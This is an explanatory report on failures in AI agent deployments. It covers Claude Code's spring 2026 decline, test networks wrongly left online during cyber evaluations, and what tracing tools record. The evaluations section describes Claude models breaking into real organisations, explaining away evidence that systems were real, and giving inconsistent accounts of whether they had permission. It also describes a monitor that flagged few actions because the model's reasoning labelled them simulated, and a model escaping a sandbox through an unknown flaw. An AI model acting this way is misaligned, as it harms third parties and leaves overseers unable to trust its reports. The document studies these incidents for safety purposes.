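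Publicity also affects the count. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the customer who had made the same API call eleven days earlier got one reply on a support forum. An operator with a smaller following than Crane's, or with more to fear from bad publicity, might tell nobody. Kumar and colleagues point out that the duplicates across their sources can't be used to estimate how many incidents all the sources missed. That estimate would require independent samples, but news sites and databases copy from one another, and incidents that nobody disclosed appear in none of them.

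Even comparisons within the registry can mislead. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems describe real harm, compared with 8% for systems that need a person's approval. This gap doesn't by itself show that approval steps prevent harm, because the records for systems with approval steps come almost entirely from security researchers who reported flaws or gave demonstrations, and such reports rarely involve harm, whatever the system. A fair comparison would require counts of both failed and successful runs on similar work, and operators seldom publish the number of successful runs.

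## The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

The businesses that lost their databases were running agents that other companies had built. Anthropic builds both the Claude models and Claude Code, the scaffold that turns them into a coding agent, so it should have been much better placed to understand its own product. In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic did not explain why until its April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the scaffold rather than to the models.

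### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | In force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, because the screen sometimes seemed frozen |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Quicker and cheaper to resume a session |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output from a new model, Opus 4.7 |

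The effort setting controls how much work the model does on each turn, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. More work usually means better answers and longer waits. Anthropic's tests had suggested that medium effort would be slightly less capable and much faster, so it made medium the default and told users about the change in a dialog box. After users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. It eventually restored the old default. Anthropic knew what it had changed but misjudged what users would prefer.

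Some users didn't know about the change. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, explained it in an online discussion. One user replied that he had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. Another pointed out that there were four ways to change such settings: a settings file, an environment variable, a typed command and a special word in the chat. A user may have to check several of these to find out which effort level is in force.

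The word limits were in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold places at the start of every prompt. The instructions were to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance, but a later evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. If the shop's drafter had run on it, refund decisions could have worsened without anyone at the shop changing any code. The changes did not affect developers who wrote their own scaffolds and called the models directly.

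### How the clearing bug worked

Like Codex, Claude Code resends the conversation with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. To save time and money, Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the prompt and reuse it for the next request. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity, and must then process the whole conversation again when the next request arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user leaves a conversation of 900,000 tokens for an hour and their next message would use a significant share of their usage limit.

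Anthropic wanted to make that message cheaper. Since the cached copy was gone anyway, Claude Code could send a shorter prompt. On the first request after an hour's break, it was supposed to send the servers an instruction to delete all but the latest block of reasoning. After that, it was supposed to go back to keeping all the new reasoning. Because of a bug, Claude Code never stopped sending the instruction, so once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request deleted all but the latest block.

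Suppose a programmer at the shop is using Claude Code to work on the payment tool. She takes a 90-minute lunch break, then sends four messages. For simplicity, each turn produces one block of reasoning, and L is the last block before lunch.

| Turn | Request | Earlier reasoning the model should receive | Earlier reasoning it receives with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow partial refunds | L | L |
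| 2 | Update the confirmation email | L, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Add tests | L, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Tidy up the payment code | L, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

On turn 1, the model reasons that amounts must stay in pence because the accounting program can't read decimals. On turn 4, it still receives its earlier edits and their results, but not that reasoning. Without the reason for using pence, it may convert everything to pounds to tidy the code. To the programmer, the agent seems to have forgotten its own decision.

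The two versions are identical on turn 1, so a test that resumed an idle session and sent a single message would not have revealed the bug. The bug did more damage if the programmer sent a message while the agent was in the middle of a task, because the message started a new turn and the model lost reasoning from that task.

Anthropic believes the bug also caused the complaints from users who reached their limits sooner. A cached prompt can be reused only up to the point where the new prompt differs from it, so deleting a block of reasoning causes cache misses. An outside audit of the decline quoted prices of $15 per million input tokens processed afresh and $1.50 per million read from the cache. At those prices, if the programmer's conversation is 100,000 tokens long, resending it over four turns should cost $1.95, with one miss and three cache reads, but it costs $6 if all four requests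 miss the cache completely. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but if their limits follow these costs, the programmer would use up her allowance about three times as fast.

### Why the causes took so long to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March, about three weeks before the clearing bug was introduced, and at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Later changes made the pattern more confusing because they affected different users at different times. On March 28, for example, a user on the default effort level who returned to an old session had two problems at once, while a user who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions had neither.

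Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because many were using a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the clearing bug harder to find. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages for internal users. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, but it also happened to affect what the model received, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version missed it.

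The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests of individual parts and the whole product. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples.

Idle sessions are routine for some users, although the postmortem calls them a corner case. The programmer Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read it, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A team that tests mainly short, fresh sessions can run thousands of them without triggering a bug that depends on a session having been idle.

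The harm from the word limits was also hard to find because it was small, and small effects take many runs to detect. Anthropic found it through ablation, which means removing lines from the system prompt and measuring how performance changes. If the 3% drop means that the share of tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%, the shop's operator would need about 3,750 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 90 for the generosity instruction. She could use fewer runs by giving both versions the same tasks, but probably still more than a small shop would want to pay for.

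Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks it used or the margin of error. When a team runs many evaluations, one may well show a 3% drop by chance. The drop appeared with both models, so chance is a less likely explanation. Even if the drop wasn't real, Anthropic lost little by withdrawing the line.

Removing one line at a time can also miss a harmful instruction. If two lines both require brevity, removing either may change nothing, because the other still applies. Testing every pair would catch this, but a prompt of 50 lines has 1,225 pairs. Anthropic says that the word limits were harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt, so such interactions do occur in practice.

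### What outsiders worked out

Users had noticed the decline long before Anthropic explained it. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and quietly rationing it. Anthropic acknowledged the shortage but said it never intentionally degrades its models.

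The most detailed outside analysis was an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ credits it to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub. The text also appears in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a post by benvanik (2026), who says Claude produced it from his data. One of the audit's main measures was how often the agent read files before changing them.

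| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 34% |

An agent that edits files without reading them is more likely to break the surrounding code, so these figures fit the complaints. But most of the decline came before any of the three changes that Anthropic's postmortem lists as causes. The agent was already down to 3.2 reads per edit in the week of February 23. The table ends three days before the clearing bug appeared, and the audit's data end two weeks before the word limits were introduced. Only the lower effort level could have contributed in the period the table covers, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms in the audit align closely with all three causes.

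Something else must have changed in February, though not necessarily at Anthropic. According to bcherny, Claude Code switched on February 9 to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. The user who wrote the audit also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. An agent writing new code may have less to read than one repairing old code, so a different mix of tasks could lower the ratio even if the agent was as good as before. The figures for the good period are also less reliable than the later ones. They come from only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 between March 8 and 23, and the weekly ratio fell from 21.8 to 6.3 during the good period itself.

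The audit links the decline to the disappearance of readable reasoning from the session files between March 5 and March 12. bcherny replied that Anthropic had only hidden the reasoning from users, and that the model was reasoning as before. The audit's own data support his claim that the change only hid the reasoning. Each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning, so the audit could estimate the length of hidden reasoning. The median had already fallen from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 560 in the first days of March, before Anthropic hid any reasoning, and was about 600 once all of it was hidden.

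Some of the audit's other claims are weaker. It reports that the number of requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March and attributes part of this to the agent's repeated mistakes. But the February request count must be incomplete, because the audit lists only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, and each prompt should need at least one request. The audit also treats variation by time of day as evidence of rationing, even though the model reasoned about 18% less outside working hours, when demand was presumably lower.

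The head of TrustedSec, a security company, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, according to Nolan. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in a single percentage. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These results are useful for judging the models' security but are not evidence of a sudden decline.

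Outsiders also had incomplete records. McCanna points out in *the text in claude codes extended thinking* that Claude Code stores a summary of its reasoning on the user's machine, not the original. An operator can log the agent's inputs, outputs and actions but cannot recover the full reasoning from the local files. Some users found the reasoning useful when they could read it. In replies to bcherny, one said it often revealed an instruction missing from the prompt, and another used it to work out why Claude had gone off track.

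Anthropic had better records, and they pointed to a problem that the postmortem doesn't mention. A few hours after his first reply, bcherny reported reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. The model had not reasoned at all on the turns where the agent made up facts, such as a list of software packages, but its answers were correct on the turns with long reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off.

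One user said this made a huge difference, while another kept getting poor results. The clearing bug was still active, so it could have caused some of the remaining failures. Anthropic may have decided that adaptive thinking was a separate matter, but a user who read only the postmortem would not know that anyone had suspected it.

### How a newer model found the bug

After finding the clearing bug, Anthropic tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught it. It gave the reviewer the code changes that introduced the bug, along with the other repositories needed to understand them. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

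This is encouraging because human reviewers had missed the bug, which depended on how Claude Code, Anthropic's servers and the model's reasoning worked together. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines may be unable to tell that an instruction meant for one request will apply to all of them. Anthropic responded by letting its reviewer read additional repositories.

But this was one bug, and the people running the test already knew which changes contained it and which repositories mattered. In March, the reviewer would have had to pick out the faulty change from all the harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and engineers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug was introduced, so Claude Code's users could not have used it to review their own code at the time.

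Reviewing a change is also easier than diagnosing a complaint, because the reviewer already knows which code to check for problems. Anthropic's investigators started with reports that Claude Code seemed forgetful, and had to work out which of many changes, if any, was responsible.

### What changed after the postmortem

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to test every system prompt change on each model with a broad set of evaluations, continue its line-by-line removal tests, and gradually release changes that might make the agent less capable. These measures address the causes of the delay quite directly, but nearly all of them happen inside the company, so outsiders can't easily check whether it kept its promises.

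According to InfoQ, a Reddit user disputed soon after the postmortem that the problem was fixed, reporting that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief. The phrases he quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits that Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true. He said his results improved after he added a program to counter the phrases' effects, but he had no controlled comparison.

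Other Reddit users complained that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only by turning on detailed logs. The postmortem doesn't address these complaints either. Delegation to a smaller model matters most to operators of automated pipelines, who may not notice a drop in quality until several steps later.

Anthropic was still adjusting the same parts of the product in August. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.237* (2026), an unofficial summary of the August 19 release, lists new guidance on brevity and new internal controls for effort. Anthropic had promised to test such changes, but a list of changes can't show whether it did.

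Better testing also wouldn't help users already dealing with a fault it missed. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during a problem as well as an explanation weeks later. Anthropic said it would explain its product decisions through a new account on X and on GitHub. The audit had asked for a count of how much the model reasoned on each request, which would be more useful to an operator because it would let users detect a drop themselves.

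Operators also have to keep up with the pace of releases. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.116 on April 20 to 2.1.237 on August 19, or 121 versions in 121 days if Anthropic skipped none. An operator who wanted to test every version before relying on it would have had about a day for each.

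## Security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic took weeks to explain the decline of Claude Code, although it had built both the models and the scaffold. Another firm had built part of the pipeline for the security tests that Anthropic ran on its models in 2026. For months, neither firm knew that some of the test machines were connected to the internet.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems, to learn which safeguards to add. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information, called the flag. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, built some of the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, and in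 four incidents Claude models looking for the flag broke into the systems of real organisations.

### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents the company found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which happened before the other three.

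| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system |
| From April | Three more incidents, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing its own tests and halts its cybersecurity evaluations |
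| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds runs that its first search missed, and the January incident among them |
| September 9 | Anthropic reports the fourth incident, a much wider search and a new account of the cause |

Anthropic started looking because of another company's disclosure, not its own monitoring. It searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

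### A network setting that neither firm had checked

Anthropic says a misunderstanding with Irregular led to the misconfiguration that left the connection open. Neither firm has explained what it thought the other had done. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. It also says Irregular plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers. The plan suggests that the two firms had no clear shared record of which exercises were supposed to be online.

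Anthropic stated in its prompt that Claude had no internet access, but Irregular had built the test environment. Someone could have checked the statement in a minute by trying to open a public website from inside the exercise. Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped.

Irregular also mistakenly gave a fictional company in one exercise the same name as a real one. It normally checks for this, but it missed the real company's little-known website. Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the intended target, came across the real company and attacked it in four separate runs. The shared name would have done no harm if the exercise had been offline. Irregular now intends to repeat its name checks before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the exercise is built.

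Other ordinary faults left models with tasks they could not finish. The research model's target was set to shut down after 24 hours, and when it did, the model searched for it on the internet. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's scaffold. The model tried to stop seven more times before the run ended.

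The two firms' accounts differ on how far the problem extended. Irregular says it originated in a single scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and the fourth came from another exercise. Irregular may mean only the exercise with the shared name, the one it mainly discusses.

That exercise affected several of Irregular's customers, each of which could see only its own runs. On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration. Meta confirmed a similar incident the following week. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether it had affected other clients.

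*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models broke into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Google learned of this at the end of July and felt that it did not have to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

Only Irregular could compare its customers' runs, but it learned of the problem from one of those customers. Anthropic's records also contained a clue. Opus 4.7 had found user accounts inside the real company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects other AI models had left them there.

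### Records that nobody read

Each run left a transcript, so the operators had the records they needed to reconstruct what happened. The January transcript showed a model trying eight times to stop, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The largest gap was in tests built by other firms. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six harmful ones, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance.

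Irregular adds that ordinary security monitors are of little use here because they flag attacks, and the exercise requires attacks. The harmful actions also tended to come only after hundreds of turns. But a monitor can detect that a supposedly sealed machine is exchanging data with the outside world without judging whether an attack is legitimate. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing OpenAI's models, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

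The organisations that Anthropic's models had entered did not warn it either. None of the three in the July report had noticed, although one was a security company. Users had complained when Claude Code got worse, but these organisations did not know that a test was taking place. The public registry where Mythos 5 published a harmful software package removed it automatically in less than an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

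### The runs that the first search missed

By July 30, Anthropic knew that some exercises had been online, but it had not identified all of them. Its first search used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of runs that had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

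Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This method was better because it looked for evidence of internet access across nearly everything instead of starting with the runs that Anthropic expected to have it. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but weak check, since a search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude could also have overlooked cases where the transcript gave an innocent explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident for this reason when the company tested it.

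Even the facts of the known incidents took several attempts to get right. The day after the September report, Anthropic corrected it to say that the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several, and that the harmful package had been available for less than an hour, not 90 minutes.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the test setup rather than the models' behavior, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt stated that the models were offline, and realistic details are normal in such exercises. Much of the models' reasoning also described the systems they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic took this to be what the models believed and called the belief arguably reasonable.

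Anthropic also saw cause for cautious optimism in the research model, the newest of the three, which stopped its attack after recognising a real company. However, Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

By August 31, Anthropic no longer thought the incidents were only operational failures. Its September report faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and for recklessness, because they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

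Anthropic had tested the July explanation by editing the evidence in a transcript near an important decision, then having the models continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 carried on because it thought the internet was simulated, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop more often. The shop's operator would run a similar test if she reran the kettle case with and without the old policy.

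| Model | What Anthropic added or changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a system was on the public internet | It always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
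| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the target that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23% of replays, nearly always by only reading information |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | It never stopped, compared with 5.5% of replays with the real name |

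The first row is the strongest evidence against the July account. The signs changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation but had little effect on its actions. Another test suggests that it could recognise signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be such signs. During the incident, the model clearly wrote that the system was real in response to the results of only 1% of its actions.

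Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it mostly stopped when something contradicted that assumption. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented its attack. A reminder of these limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The replays also make it less reassuring that the research model stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

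The models gave inconsistent answers when asked directly. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the real company's system, but when Anthropic then asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise. An operator who asked only one of these questions could easily get the wrong explanation.

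Still, Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This doesn't contradict its admission, because the mistake in July was relying on that evidence alone. The replays also have weaknesses, since they began with the model's earlier misconduct already in the transcript, which may have encouraged more of it, and other AI models graded most of the results. Tools for examining the models' internal activity found only weak evidence that Mythos 5 was less sure than it sounded. There is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief doesn't explain its conduct, but it is much less clear whether the model knew the internet was real.

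Stated reasoning can mislead monitors as well. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning isn't always better, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not written that it had caused harm.

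Anthropic could also look for causes in training, which Irregular could not do. It found no single cause, but it regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had also trained a version with those exercises, but staff found the one without them more usable, and tests showed only a slight decline in its conduct. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

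Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline. The July report was right that the network setting made the incidents possible, but it was too quick to treat that as an explanation of what the models did.

Nearly all the evidence about the cause comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models, although it did revise its account in a way that makes the models look worse. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but it does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate and fairly light METR review, based only on a report Anthropic wrote in August.

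### How much the models' ability matters

These were some of the most capable models in the world, running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so their operators' difficulties may have little relevance to a refund pipeline.

The machines at Irregular would have been online even if they had run only a simple script, so the network mistake didn't depend on the models. The models there used a connection that was already open. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an otherwise isolated environment. An operator with a perfect list of network settings could have missed that flaw.

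The models' ability matters more to the damage, since a much weaker model might have reached the internet and achieved nothing there. But the models didn't need exceptional skill. Anthropic says they used basic techniques, and Irregular says most leading models could easily have broken into the company with the shared name.

Irregular also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about how any particular model behaves, but Anthropic's replays suggest otherwise. Anthropic started nine models from the point where Opus 4.7 first found the real company. Opus 4.7 held back on the next turn about 17% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 about 82%. The models clearly differed on that turn, though this doesn't establish how a whole run would have ended.

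Explaining the models' conduct was harder than finding the open connection, and here the models' ability did matter. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and some contained about 2,000 actions. A person reading a transcript could see that Claude had entered a real company's system and that something had gone wrong. Anthropic took about six more weeks after its first report to find out why, and it had access to the models' internals, which few operators have.

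Anthropic's new rules for outside testers deal mainly with the simpler problem. Testers should check that an exercise is sealed before every evaluation and confirm that the model can complete it. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if the operator is wrong about the network. The instruction would still set a limit in that case.

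It is less clear how well Anthropic can predict what its models would do if such a mistake happened again. Its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misconduct this serious, and had never included a security exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution. In a new simulated exercise of that kind, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake, which was true in this exercise.

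## Tracing tools and what their records leave out

Anthropic could find the January incident in August because its tests had stored full transcripts. Operators of ordinary pipelines have to set up such recording in advance, usually with a tracing tool. Most builders in LangChain's survey had done so, but tracing tools differ greatly in what they store.

### Spans, parents and attributes

A tracing tool records each operation in a run, such as a model call or a search, as a span. A span has a name, a start time, an end time and attributes, which are labelled facts such as the model's name. It also has its own identifier and, if it is part of a larger operation, the identifier of that operation's span, called its parent. Software uses the parent identifiers to draw the run as a tree.

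The links can break when work passes from one program to another. The first program has to hand over the trace's identifier, and the second has to attach it to its own spans. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK does this automatically, so when one agent starts another, the second agent's calls appear beneath the tool call that started it. If the first program doesn't pass the identifier on, the second program's work shows up as a separate trace, and the operator may not realise that the two belong together.

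OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, publishes standard names for the spans and attributes of AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires tools to record the operation type and provider name for each call to an agent, plus the error type if the call fails. It recommends recording the model that answered, the number of tokens in and out, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. Prompts and answers are "opt-in", so a tool should record them only if someone turns this on.

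OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, lists changes to them in five versions, from 1.37 to 1.41. One version renamed the provider attribute, and another added a span for document searches. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that in August the conventions there still had "Development" status and no official release.

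OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI were still not stable in October, according to a Chinese-language post by Fngi (2026), *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*. Fngi warns that a dashboard can silently miss data when an attribute's name changes. If the shop's dashboard counted model calls by the old provider attribute, an update to the tracing library could make the count fall without any error message. OpenTelemetry asks existing libraries to keep the old names until the user chooses the new ones, which reduces this risk if the libraries comply.

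### One wrong refund, span by span

Suppose the shop traced the kettle refund under these conventions. The drafter received two conflicting passages, searched again, got the same two, and proposed a refund.

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Default record | Extra content, if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund request | None | 0.0–14.0 | Name and times | None |
| 2. Model call (sorter) | 1 | 0.0–1.2 | Model, 240 tokens in, 9 out | The customer's message and the label "damaged goods" |
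| 3. Document search | 1 | 1.2–1.5 | Name of the data source | Search text and identifiers of two passages |
| 4. Agent (drafter) | 1 | 1.5–9.6 | Agent's name and version | Standing instructions, including the line about generosity |
| 5. Model call | 4 | 1.5–4.8 | Model, 2,100 tokens in, 60 out | Both passages and a request to search again |
| 6. Tool call (policy search) | 4 | 4.8–5.1 | Tool's name | Search text and the same two passages |
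| 7. Model call | 4 | 5.1–9.6 | Model, 2,860 tokens in, 180 out | A draft that cites the sixty-day rule |
| 8. Model call (checker) | 1 | 9.6–12.4 | Model, 1,300 tokens in, 15 out | The draft, the passages and an approval |
| 9. Tool call (payment) | 1 | 12.4–14.0 | Tool's name | Order number, amount and confirmation |

With the default settings, the operator can see that the pipeline searched the policies twice and then paid, but not what the searches found. No span contains an error, because every operation worked.

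With the extra content, she can reconstruct the run. The search span alone might not be enough, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but not its text. If someone has since deleted the old policy file, she can't use the identifier to retrieve its text, but span 5 still contains the text as part of the drafter's prompt.

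The trace is less useful for listing what the pipeline contains. It covers the parts that ran but may omit tools the drafter could have used and didn't. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the full list of available tools by default because the list can be long.

The trace also doesn't show whether the sixty-day rule or the line about generosity caused the refund, but it contains the exact prompt, so the operator can rerun the case, removing each in turn. Before she makes a change, such as deleting the policy file that also held the rule on gifts, she can test it on past cases from stored traces.

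### What a complete-looking trace can omit

Tools often leave content out because prompts are long and may contain personal data. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide to Claude Code, lists separate switches for logging prompts, responses and tool details, all off by default. But Anthropic's add-ins for Excel and Word send prompts and the inputs and outputs of tools to any monitoring server the customer has set up. A company that uses both products could have a full record of a change to a spreadsheet but only an outline of a change to its code. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under tighter access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span. This would suit the shop, whose customers give their names and addresses.

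Turning on every tracing option doesn't reveal what a provider withholds. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent for the customer, the record of an agent's thinking contains only a type, an identifier and a time. The operator can tell that the model reasoned before it acted, but can't read the reasoning.

A trace may also leave out steps that run inside another company's service. When a pipeline calls an agent on a vendor's servers, the pipeline's own tracing tool can record the call only from outside. If the shop rented its drafter this way, the trace would still include span 4, but not spans 5 to 7 unless the vendor supplied them. Some vendors do supply such records, including Anthropic, which began a public beta in October 2026 that lets customers export traces from its platform, including Managed Agents, to their own monitoring tools, as Smith (2026) reports in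 *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*.

A trace can also mislead operators about which model ran and with what settings. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may not be the real one, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models. Version 1.40 of the conventions has an attribute for temperature but none for reasoning effort, the setting that Anthropic lowered in Claude Code in March. Under those conventions, traces from before and after the change would name the same model. An operator might notice shorter answers but wouldn't find the reason in the trace.

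Traces also often omit permissions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies published since 2024 and found that their logging methods usually capture inputs, outputs and timings, but less often capture reasoning, permissions or the links between agents. A trace of the PocketOS deletion could have included the call that erased the volume without showing that a token created for managing web domains was allowed to make it.

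A busy service may keep only a sample of its traces to save storage, so some runs leave no trace. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that a tool should supply when a span begins, so that software can decide then whether to keep it, before anyone knows how the run will end. If the shop kept 5% of its traces at random, it would most likely have no trace of a particular disputed refund. Common faults would still turn up. If the old rule affected 40 refunds a day, the shop would have an 87% chance of keeping at least one of those traces each day.

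Failures can destroy records as well. The Claude Agent SDK sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default, and Anthropic warns that any data not yet sent is lost if the program is killed. If the monitoring server is unreachable, the agent keeps working and by default reports no error. Runs interrupted by a sudden restart are therefore the most likely to be missing their last spans, and they are also the runs in which the refund pipeline might pay a customer twice.

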